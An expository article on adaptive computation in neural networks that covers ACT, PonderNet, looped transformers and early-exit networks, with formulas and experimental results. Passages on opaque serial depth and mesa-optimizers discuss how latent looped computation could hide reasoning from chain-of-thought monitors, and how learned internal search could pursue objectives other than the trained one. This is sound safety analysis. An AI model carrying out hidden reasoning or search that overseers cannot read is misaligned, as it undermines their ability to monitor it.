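# Adaptive computation time, halting and variable-depth inference in neural networks

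## Fixed depth, variable depth and what would count as internal search

Adaptive computation, or variable-depth inference, covers methods that let a neural network spend more computing on some inputs than on others. Most networks cannot do this, because their designers choose the number of layers before training and every input passes through all of them. *Learning When to Halt With Adaptive Computation Time*, by Graves, Vinyals and colleagues, describes a similar limit in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. The number of steps these networks ran depended on the length of the data and the experimenters' choices. Graves and colleagues wanted the network to set this number itself, partly to save computing on ordinary tasks such as translation, and partly because problems like pathfinding vary so much in difficulty.

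People often solve pathfinding problems by search. They try a route and back up if they hit a dead end. If a network can compute for as long as a problem requires, perhaps it can learn to do something similar in its internal vectors, without outputting the steps. We need some terms to ask whether a network can do this and whether any existing network does.

### What happens in a forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, it learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, compares this vector to a dictionary entry, with "bank" having the same one whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit.

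The transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, adapts these entries to the sentence by passing the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes a layer with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received.

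Attention works as follows. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the result for each token is the weighted average of the values:

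$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. When "river" is nearby, the value for "river" gets a large weight in the vector for "bank". Models that generate text also apply a mask that gives later tokens a weight of zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

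A forward pass is one run through the whole stack. At the end of it, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts another pass. Because of the mask, the new token doesn't change the vectors of earlier tokens, so the software stores their keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Each pass then takes much less computation, but the new token still has to go through every layer.

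Nothing in this procedure depends on how hard the next token is to predict. A model uses the same number of layers to complete "the capital of France is" as to produce the middle digit of a long multiplication. Today's leading models have around 100 layers, according to *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026), about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) intervened on the layers of pretrained models to test whether they make fuller use of those layers on harder inputs. It found that the depth of processing did not change with the complexity of the input, and that the second half of the layers did not build further on the intermediate results of earlier ones.

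### Total compute and serial depth

"More computing" can mean more total compute, which is the number of operations performed, or more serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Applying a cryptographic scrambling function to 100 different numbers takes 100 operations, but none needs the result of another, so 100 processors can finish in the time of one operation, and the serial depth is 1. Applying the function to a single number, then to the result, and so on 100 times also takes 100 operations, but each has to wait for the one before. No shortcut is known, so extra processors don't help, and the serial depth is 100.

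Many jobs can be done only partly in parallel. Adding up 100 numbers takes 99 additions, but many of them can happen at the same time. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on, takes seven rounds. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to make the same point in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because in the hard puzzle each blank depends on the others.

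Measuring a network's serial depth requires a rule for what counts as a step, and "layer" is too loose. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows a rule from complexity theory. It treats the computation as a circuit of elementary operations with at most two inputs each, and defines depth as the length of the longest path from input to output, minimised over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table would make almost any function shallow. The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Leaving out bias terms, it performs 47 operations, but the longest path has length 9, with 2 steps for the first hidden layer, 4 for the second and 3 for the output. For real models nobody can check every possible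 circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 family, they range from 4,490 for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$D \approx L\,(17+\log_2 S+4\log_2 d)$$

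Here $D$ is the depth, and both logarithms round up to whole numbers. With vectors of length 4,096, each layer contributes 75 steps on a text of 1,024 tokens and 82 steps on a text 128 times as long. Depth therefore increases slightly with text length and does not depend on difficulty. Widening the vectors adds a lot of total compute but hardly any depth. Only $L$ has a large effect on $D$.

In a recurrent network, the state at each position depends on the state before it, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text, and training is slow. To avoid this, "Attention Is All You Need" replaced recurrence with attention, which connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations per layer. This allowed training to run in parallel but removed the serial steps that recurrence had supplied.

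### Ways to vary the depth

A model can vary its depth by running only some of its layers. With early exit, it answers from an intermediate layer once some test suggests that the answer is ready. With routing, a learned gate sends some tokens through a layer and lets others skip it. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers to copy or sort sequences of ten tokens. Sorting, unlike copying, requires comparisons, and the gates kept more of the network active for it, 73 per cent on average, although no training label marked it as the harder task. Both methods can only reduce depth, so a model with 48 layers can use fewer than 48 but not more.

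Looping removes that limit. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times with the same weights, and each loop takes the previous loop's output as its input. This separates the depth a model stores from the depth it executes, as *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) puts it, though each extra loop still requires the full computation of the block. Ouro-2.6B, a model examined in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), runs its 48 layers four times, for an executed depth of 192 layers. In the basic version of looping, *LT2* (2026) notes, every token goes through the same number of loops. Depth varies with the input only when the designers add a halting mechanism, a part or rule that ends the loops earlier for some tokens than for others.

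A network can also refine a whole output in rounds. An energy-based model assigns each pair of input and candidate answer a number, called the energy, that is low when the two fit. Inference starts from a poor answer and changes it bit by bit to lower the energy. A diffusion language model starts from a text of blanks or noise and fills in or revises many positions at once in each denoising step. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma allows 48 steps, but according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its stopping rule usually ends the process after 12 to 16.

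The boundaries between these designs are not sharp. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks, are equivalent to looped transformers with some extra padding tokens. In practice, the designs differ mostly in what they pass from one round to the next, which is a set of internal vectors in a looped model and a complete draft of the answer in the others.

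### How this differs from a chain of thought

An ordinary transformer can already take more serial steps by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes requires a forward pass and is then fed back into the first layer as input, so the number of passes can grow with the problem even though every pass has the same depth.

Written tokens can carry results from a model's upper layers back to its lower ones, which the key-value cache cannot do. At layer 20, a token can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens as they entered layer 20, but not on anything that layer 21 or above computed from them. Inside the model, information moves forward along the text and upward through the layers, never down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer has to pass through the written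 tokens. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that a token carries only about 17 bits, against some 100,000 in the final layer's vector, but people can read the tokens. Korbak's group does not treat this readability as guaranteed, since a model could come to use words in a sense of its own, but argues that training on human text gives words their usual meaning by default.

Loops need no such channel, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure *opaque* serial depth, the longest path between two points that a person could interpret. A thousand tokens of written reasoning leave opaque depth at that of one forward pass. Repeating the full stack $k$ times multiplies it by $k$, and a model that fed its final vector back in place of a word for 1,000 steps would multiply it by 1,000. For this reason, safety researchers were alarmed by a press report that OpenAI's Astra loops its layers, as *What's neuralese and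 why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes. Diffusion models are harder to classify. If only text passes from one round to the next, and half-finished drafts count as readable, the opaque depth stays at a single pass. DiffusionGemma also passes on internal vectors, so Sheffield and colleagues class it among the designs with high opaque depth.

### Search and mesa-optimizers

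Unseen steps are most worrying if they amount to search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. It calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A chess program that generates moves, scores the resulting positions and picks the best is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search that led to its shape. The definition depends on the algorithm inside the system, so behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system is an optimizer.

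Training is a search through possible settings of a network's weights, and Hubinger's group calls the training algorithm the base optimizer. The network it finds may also run a search of its own, in which case they call the network a mesa-optimizer. The criterion the network uses to pick its outputs, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to aim for red things instead. The term "mesa-optimizer" applies only when the search is learned, so TreeQN, a game-playing agent that looks ahead through a tree of latent states, is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because its programmers built the tree in.

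The definition has known weaknesses. Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" on the podcast AXRP (2021), and Hubinger et al. (2019) concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of system they fear, one that pushes coherently towards an unsafe goal. "Internal search" is a more modest notion. It means that the network generates, compares and revises candidate answers or plans in its latent state, the vectors it carries from step to step. A network that tries digits in a Sudoku grid and drops the ones that clash would qualify, even if it had no aim beyond the grid.

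### Four conditions for open-ended search

A fixed stack does not rule out search altogether. In 100 layers there is room to weigh a few candidates side by side, or to look a few moves ahead. It does rule out a search that continues for as long as the problem demands, and a network capable of that would have to meet four conditions:

1. The number of steps depends on the input.
2. The architecture sets no low ceiling on that number.
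3. The latent state holds candidate solutions, or partial ones.
4. Further steps compare or revise them, so that harder instances get solved.

The first two concern architecture, so one can largely check them from the design. Early exit and routing satisfy the first but fail the second, because the full stack limits the number of steps. A looped model with a fixed number of loops fails the first, however large the number. Whether a ceiling is too low depends on the task, since 192 layers are plenty for finishing a sentence but may be far too few for a maze with a thousand turns. A design shows only that the number of steps *can* vary, and experiments are needed to show whether it follows difficulty. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested this on data where the difficulty of each token is known. The paper introduces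 artificial tasks with adjustable difficulty for that purpose.

The last two conditions need evidence from trained models, because the same architecture can run very different algorithms. Suppose a looped network learns to add long numbers digit by digit. It takes more steps for longer numbers, has no fixed limit on steps, and holds a partial answer in its state, and extra steps let it solve larger problems. But this algorithm involves no choice between alternatives, so the network has nothing to compare or undo and is not searching. Evidence of search therefore has to come from the latent state as well as from better scores with more loops.

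*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning in Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model whose number of loops can be increased after training. It tested the model on arithmetic problems with written reasoning suppressed, and decoded the latent state into words at each step. Intermediate results did not clearly appear before the final answer, as they should have if the loops stood in for a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, extra loops helped only marginally and left the model far behind models that reason in text. These results are evidence against hidden step-by-step reasoning in Huginn, but weaker evidence about search, because simple arithmetic seldom requires search and decoding into words would miss candidates that the network stores in some other form.

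## Learning when to halt: adaptive computation time and PonderNet

To match its depth to its input, a network has to learn when to stop, and ordinary training is badly suited to teaching this. Training computes the gradient, which describes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, a measure of the network's error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The number of steps has no useful gradient, because it stays at 3 while the weights change a little and then jumps to 2.

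*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) replaced the yes-or-no decision to stop with fractions that change smoothly. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) turned the fractions into probabilities. Most halting gates in recent looped transformers are variants of these two designs.

### Adaptive computation time, step by step

A recurrent network normally updates its state once for each element of a sequence. With adaptive computation time (ACT), it can update the state several times per element, using the same weights each time. A flag in the input marks the first update for each element, which distinguishes a new element from a repeated one.

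After update $n$, an extra unit reads the state $s_n$ and outputs a halting value between 0 and 1:

$$h_n=\sigma(W_h s_n+b_h)$$

Here $W_h$ and $b_h$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first step $N$ where the total reaches $1-\epsilon$. Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. Without $\epsilon$, every element would need at least two updates, because a sigmoid never reaches 1.

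The halting values then serve as weights in an average. Their total usually overshoots 1, so the last step gets only the remainder, $R$, that brings the weights to exactly 1:

$$R=1-\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}h_n \qquad\qquad s=\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}h_n s_n+R\,s_N$$

The network carries the averaged state $s$ forward and averages its outputs in the same way.

Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.2, so the network stops at step 3. The remainder is $1-0.4=0.6$, and the final state is the average of the three states, weighted by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Any third halting value of at least 0.59 would give the same result.

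Averaging states makes sense only if a point between two states represents something between what each represents. Graves defended this assumption by arguing that vectors inside neural networks tend to behave roughly linearly. He also expected the weights to concentrate on a single step as training went on, which would leave nothing to average.

### The ponder cost and its gradient

With no pressure to stop, networks trained this way drift towards using as many steps as they can. Graves therefore added a ponder cost of $N+R$ for each element, multiplied by a time penalty $\tau$:

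$$\hat{L}=L+\tau\sum_t (N_t+R_t)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss and $t$ runs over the elements of the sequence. In the example, $N+R=3+0.6=3.6$. The aim is to reduce $N$, and $R$ is included because it has a nonzero gradient with respect to the halting values. If the first halting value rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the sum falls to 3.5, although the network still runs three steps.

Raising the second halting value instead, from 0.3 towards 0.89, gradually lowers the cost from 3.6 towards 3.01. At 0.89 the first two values add up to 0.99, so the network stops at step 2, the remainder becomes 0.9, and the cost drops abruptly to 2.9. ACT's training rule does not account for that drop, because it treats $N$ as a constant and uses only the slope of $R$, which is −1 for every halting value before the last and 0 for the last one.

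This is why Banino and colleagues call ACT's gradient for the computation penalty biased. It is the gradient of the remainder, which is only a proxy for the number of steps. Each early halting value gets the same gradient from the penalty, however close the network is to halting a step sooner.

The ordinary loss pushes back. For any step before the last, the combined gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\hat{L}}{\partial h_n}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}(y_n-y_N)+\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}(s_n-s_N)-\tau$$

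where $y_n$ is the output at step $n$. The first two terms measure how much the error would grow if some weight moved from the last step to step $n$. Training raises $h_n$ whenever that damage is smaller than $\tau$, so the penalty works as a price, and the right price depends on how much an extra step is worth on the task at hand.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a small example in which extra steps are worth nothing on the easy inputs and 1/4 each on a hard one. Any constant penalty per step between 0 and 1/4 leads to the ideal result of one step for the easy inputs and four for the hard one. Above 1/4, every input gets one step. A constant penalty can therefore produce depth that varies with the input, but only within a range that the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

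A time penalty above the workable range is also hard to recover from, because the gradient for the last halting value is zero. When a network stops after one update, its first halting value is also its last, so training has no direct signal to lengthen the computation. Nor does training compare the first answer with the one a second update would have given. The network can regain the extra steps only through changes in weights that it also uses for other inputs.

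Later experience partly fits this account. *LT2* left ACT out of pretraining partly because small changes in the penalty could switch a model from taking one step on every token to taking the maximum on every token. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, measured this effect in language models of 140 million parameters, each allowed up to eight steps, trained at seven penalties between 0.0001 and 1. At the two lowest penalties, the models ran nearly all eight steps. From 0.1 upwards, every token stopped after one step at almost all threshold settings. The number of steps varied appreciably from token to token only at penalties of 0.01 and 0.03.

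Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, had the opposite problem. Their network answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and some questions need a long chain of comparisons. With ACT, changing the penalty did not affect the number of steps, which averaged 3.2 even when the penalty was zero. They attribute this to the lack of a gradient for the step count.

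### Five tasks for ACT

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and one real-world task, training 20 networks from different random starts at each penalty. On the artificial tasks, a sequence counted as wrong if its output contained any mistake.

In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and must report whether the count of non-zero numbers is odd or even. A small network that looks at the input once got almost 40 per cent wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 per cent. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the count of non-zero numbers. At some of the lowest penalties, the number of steps rose sharply once that count passed about 32, probably because those networks had learned an inefficient method.

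In the logic task, the network receives two bits and a list of up to ten logic gates, such as AND and XOR, to apply one after another. The result becomes a starting bit for the next list. ACT cut the error from about 20 per cent to almost zero at penalties of 0.01 or below. Step counts rose as the lists grew from five gates to ten, but they were hard to explain for the shortest lists, where some networks took more than ten steps to apply a single gate.

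In the addition task, the network reads up to five numbers of up to five digits each and gives the running sum. ACT networks solved this perfectly at every penalty. Those that used the fewest steps took about one more step for each extra digit, as adding by hand does. Results were weaker on sorting, where the network received between 2 and 15 random numbers, one at a time. ACT cut the error from about 12 per cent to 6, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. Most of their extra steps came near the end of the input, when most of the comparisons have to happen.

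The real-world task was to predict the next character in raw Wikipedia text. ACT hardly improved the predictions, and the networks took few extra steps. Those steps clustered at the spaces between words, with even more at commas and full stops. They did not increase over random identification numbers, where more computing could not have helped, even though measures of the network's uncertainty rose there. The step count was therefore tracking something other than plain unpredictability.

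In most of these results, depth increases with difficulty, but this doesn't show whether adapting the depth helped or whether the extra depth alone did. To separate the two effects, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a network that updates its state a fixed number of times per element. Two updates were enough for parity, which the network learned in 22,000 training steps. The fastest ACT network took 53,000 steps and averaged 1.81 updates. Three updates were enough for addition, while the ACT networks that solved the task averaged 5.1 and 6.7.

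So on these two tasks, ACT's advantage over an ordinary recurrent network came simply from making more updates. The experimenter still has to find the right fixed number by trial for each task, since two updates solved parity but not addition. ACT's penalty also has to be tuned by trial for each task, but a number of updates is easier to understand.

### PonderNet: a chance of stopping at each step

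Banino and colleagues kept ACT's halting unit and changed what its output means. In PonderNet the value at step $n$, written $\lambda_n$, is the probability of stopping there, given that the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is then the chance of getting past every earlier step, times $\lambda_n$:

$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

The same three halting values as before now give different numbers:

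| Step | Halting value | Running total in ACT | Weight in ACT | Probability of stopping in PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 |
| Later | – | – | 0 | 0.126 |

ACT stops at step 3, but PonderNet has a 0.126 probability of continuing past it, because a value of 0.8 leaves a one-in-five chance of going on if it reaches that step. If step 3 is the maximum, the designer can assign the leftover probability to it, which raises its share to 0.63, or scale up all three probabilities so that they add to 1. During training, PonderNet continues until the stopping probabilities add up to more than 0.95, so here it would compute at least a fourth step. At test time, it draws a random number after each step to decide whether to stop, then returns only the output of the step where it stopped.

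The training loss has two parts:

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\,L(y,\hat{y}_n)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_G(\lambda_p)\big)$$

The first part is the expected error. PonderNet computes the error of each step's answer $\hat{y}_n$ against the correct answer $y$ and averages these errors, whereas ACT averages the answers and computes the error of the result. ACT's error can therefore be zero even when every step is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 6 and three steps output 0, 0 and 10, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. ACT's average is exactly 6, so its error is zero, while PonderNet would count squared errors of 36, 36 and 16.

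The second part replaces the ponder cost. $p_G$ is a geometric distribution, the one that describes how long it takes to get the first head from a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda_p$. With $\lambda_p=0.5$ the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the average wait is $1/\lambda_p$, or two steps. The distribution serves as a prior, an advance guess about how long the network should run. The KL divergence measures how far the network's own stopping probabilities depart from it:

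$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G)=\sum_n p_n\log\frac{p_n}{p_G(n)}$$

If the example allows at most four steps and assigns the remaining probability to the fourth, the network's halting probabilities are 0.1, 0.27, 0.504 and 0.126, and the prior's are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The divergence is 0.56, mainly because of step 3, where the network's probability is about four times the prior's. Banino and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so the divergence would add less than 0.006 to the loss.

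Unlike the ponder cost, the KL term does not always favour fewer steps. Under a prior with a mean of ten steps, it penalises a network that always stops after one. The term also encourages the network to leave some probability on every step, so training keeps trying different depths and is less likely to get stuck at a single depth. Every quantity in the loss changes smoothly with the halting values, which removes the bias in ACT's gradient. However, training must score the output of every step. If several PonderNet modules feed into one another, the computation grows exponentially with the number of modules, whereas ACT's grows linearly.

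### PonderNet's results

On the parity task, Banino and colleagues found that PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It failed only with $\lambda_p=0.9$, which gives a prior mean of about one step. When the prior mean was ten steps, the network learned to use about three, so the prior influenced the number of steps but did not determine it. ACT solved the task for only a few values of its computation penalty, and its results varied widely between random starts.

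That comparison probably overstates PonderNet's advantage. The nonzero penalties tested for ACT here all lie between 0.0002 and 0.02, inside the range where Graves had reported average errors below 5 per cent, so part of the difference must come from the training set-up. The difference still supports the complaint that ACT is fragile, since it worked in one laboratory and mostly failed in another on nearly the same task.

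A harder test used vectors of 96 numbers. The networks trained on vectors with 1 to 48 non-zero entries and were then tested on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect on these and took about five steps, nearly twice as many as on the original task. ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet's result here is more impressive than in the first comparison, because its halting unit added steps on inputs harder than any in training, and those steps led to correct answers.

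The other two tasks used transformers. One was bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about very short stories. A transformer with PonderNet and the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer that halts by ACT, both solved all 20 kinds, with average errors of 0.15 and 0.29 respectively. The error varied between runs by far more than this gap, so the two were about equally accurate. They differed more clearly in computation, as PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161.

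In paired associative inference, the network's memory holds pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C. Given A, the network must pick C over a decoy from another chain, although it never saw A and C together. PonderNet got 97.9 per cent of these questions right, the Universal Transformer 85.6, and MEMO, a network designed for this task, 98.3. On questions about pairs that were in the memory, PonderNet and the Universal Transformer were within about a percentage point of each other, so PonderNet's gain was specific to joining two pairs.

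### Longer sums

Two studies from 2026 applied PonderNet's halting to addition, where one can test whether a network has learned a procedure that also works on longer numbers. In *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained single-layer looped transformers with a separate halting decision for each token. They wrote the digits in reverse, so that carries run in reading order, but gave the network no information about digit positions.

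Networks trained on numbers of up to 10, 20 and 40 digits stayed above 99 per cent accuracy up to 13, 34 and 72 digits respectively. The number of loops grew with the length of the answer, even beyond the training lengths. A version without halting, which always ran 40 loops, learned the training lengths but did much worse on longer sums.

The researchers also examined how the latent state changed across loops. Each digit's correct value became readable at a later loop than the previous digit's, and the probability of halting rose once the digit was readable. This resembles the imagined adder of the previous section. The network seems to apply a fixed procedure digit by digit, with no sign that it compares alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational, because they did not intervene on the state to see whether the answer changed.

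Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, got a much worse result from a PonderNet-style rule. They trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, written in the usual order, and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. Models trained with the PonderNet-style rule solved 29.4 per cent of the longer sums, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs. Models always trained with 20 loops solved 34.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. A sum counted as solved if *any* of a range of loop counts gave the right answer, so halting at the wrong time cannot explain the failure. The loops had learned a procedure that worked less well on longer sums.

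Reversed digits make addition easier, which may account for part of the disagreement. It is also unclear how much of the good result comes from halting, because when Ibrahimli and colleagues removed the halting unit, they also removed the loss that scores many depths at once. Kuo and colleagues found that averaging the loss over neighbouring depths, without learned halting, cut the standard deviation between runs from 9.9 points to 3.9 and raised accuracy somewhat. Training a model to answer after different numbers of loops could therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of learned halting. The comparison without halting also rests on a single run.

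### Does the network choose to stop?

ACT stops computing when it halts, but its answer is a weighted average of the states from all the steps it ran, rather than the state from one chosen step. In the worked example, four tenths of the final state comes from steps before the last one. Some later designs don't stop early at all. The network in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) always runs every step and learns only how to weight them. This saves no computation, and the network's "time used" measures how much the answer relies on later steps.

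An average over steps can also understate how much computation a network does. Graves tried treating his halting values as probabilities and penalizing the expected number of steps. Networks trained this way set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and stopped much later. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at step 10, the expected count is $0.98\times1+0.02\times10=1.18$, although the network has run ten steps. The tenth state has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the networks made its numbers so large that it dominated anyway. PonderNet prevents this by scoring each step's answer separately, so a useless answer at step 1 would account for almost all of the loss.

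PonderNet randomly samples the step at which to stop, using its stopping probabilities. With the probabilities in the example, the same input stops at step 1 in a tenth of runs and at step 3 in half of them. *PALBERT* (2022), which adds PonderNet-style halting to a language model, replaced the sampling with a fixed rule that stops as soon as the stopping probabilities add up to a set threshold. This made the model more accurate.

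However, such a rule changes how many steps the network runs. Wu and colleagues describe a token whose probabilities average 3.7 steps out of a possible eight. Because 18 per cent of the probability is on the eighth step, a rule that waits for 90 per cent has to run all eight. This was typical of the models they trained on a mixture of all the states. The halting units predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 steps, but the models ran 7.6 to 7.9. Drawing the stopping step at random brought the count down to the predicted average but made the predictions worse by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly the gap between their smallest model and one nine times as large. The training loss had measured only the mixture, so the individual states were not usable as answers, much like the outputs of 0, 0 and 10 above.

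Eyzaguirre and Soto's network keeps the average and can still stop safely. At each step it updates a running answer and a number $p_n$ that limits how far any later step can change that answer. It runs all its steps in training, so the gradient is exact. At test time it stops once the second most likely answer can no longer overtake the first. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.9, the next has 0.05, $p_n$ is 0.01 and five steps remain, the leader cannot fall below about 0.86 and the other cannot rise above 0.10, so more steps would not change which answer leads. On the picture questions, this network took more steps for harder kinds of question, which ACT had largely failed to do.

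A more direct test of whether a network adapts its step counts to its inputs is to give each input the number of steps meant for another. If the network does just as well, the counts carried no useful information about the inputs. Wu and colleagues ran this test on a model that used about three steps per token and was trained with a strong prior and PonderNet's method of scoring every step. Shuffling the counts among tokens raised its loss by 0.008 bits per byte, about two fifths of its lead over a model that ran the same average number of steps on every token. Matching steps to tokens therefore helped, but most of the lead came from training that had made the model good at answering early on any token.

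## Early-exit networks: answering from an intermediate layer

ACT and PonderNet control how many times a network repeats a single set of weights. An early-exit network instead has a stack of different layers and can stop partway through it. Some of the intermediate layers have output heads, which are small parts that turn a layer's vectors into a probability for each possible answer. The network stops at the first head whose answer passes a test.

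### Heads, losses and exit rules

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added one or two extra heads to image classifiers and trained all the heads together. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors $L_n$ at the $N$ heads:

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nL_n$$

The experimenter picks the weights $w_n$, whereas PonderNet uses the network's own stopping probabilities. The loss therefore contains no decision about when to stop. That comes from a separate rule, which BranchyNet bases on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

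$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03. If inputs exit when entropy is below 0.2, the first input would exit and the second would continue to the next layer. Other rules require the top probability to exceed a threshold, or several successive heads to agree.

Suppose a network has 32 layers and one early exit at layer 8, where 60 per cent of inputs leave. Inputs then use an average of $0.6\times8+0.4\times32=17.6$ layers, 45 per cent fewer than the full network. This leaves out the exit test, which in a language model requires a head to score every token in the vocabulary. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) puts this scoring at the equivalent of 2.4 layers of computation for a model with 7 billion parameters and 9.2 for one with 0.5 billion. An input that leaves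 early needs those scores anyway, but one that continues has to be scored again at the last layer. At 2.4 layers per test, the repeated scoring adds $0.4\times2.4$, or about one layer, to the average.

BranchyNet's speedup depended heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, 94 per cent of images left a small network at the first exit, and the network ran 4.7 times as fast on a graphics processor with no loss of accuracy. On small photographs, 45 per cent of images went through all 110 layers of a larger network, which ran 1.9 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 per cent. These timings are for one image at a time. The gain shrinks when images are processed in batches because the next batch can't start until the slowest image has finished.

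### Correct answers lost on the way up

*Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017) introduced an architecture that can give an answer whenever computing time runs out. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) instead attached six heads to existing image classifiers. In one version they froze the original weights and trained only the heads, so they could follow a prediction from layer to layer without altering it.

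Many predictions were correct well before the last layer, which Kaya and colleagues called overthinking. This wastes computation, since the full depth was unnecessary for 95 per cent of images in a ten-class task and 69 per cent in a harder 200-class task. Overthinking in the narrower sense is destructive, because later layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On the harder task, a VGG-16 network's final prediction was right for 59 per cent of images, but at least one of its seven predictions was right for 75 per cent. For one image, the first head correctly predicted a banana but the final layer predicted ice cream, apparently because of details at the banana's exposed tip.

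Most of that 16-point gap cannot be closed in practice, because picking the right head for each image would require knowing the answer. When Kaya and colleagues used a confidence threshold on the frozen VGG-16, accuracy rose by less than two points. The correct answers that later layers would overturn had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so the rule tended to send these images on to the later layers. Exit rules are also open to attack. *A Panda?* (2020) presents crafted images that removed 90 to 100 per cent of the benefit of exits.

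### Missing keys and values

Early exit causes a problem in text generation that image classifiers don't have. Suppose one token exits at layer 8 and the next goes through all 32 layers. At layer 20, the second token's attention needs the first token's key and value for that layer, but these were never computed because the first token exited at layer 8.

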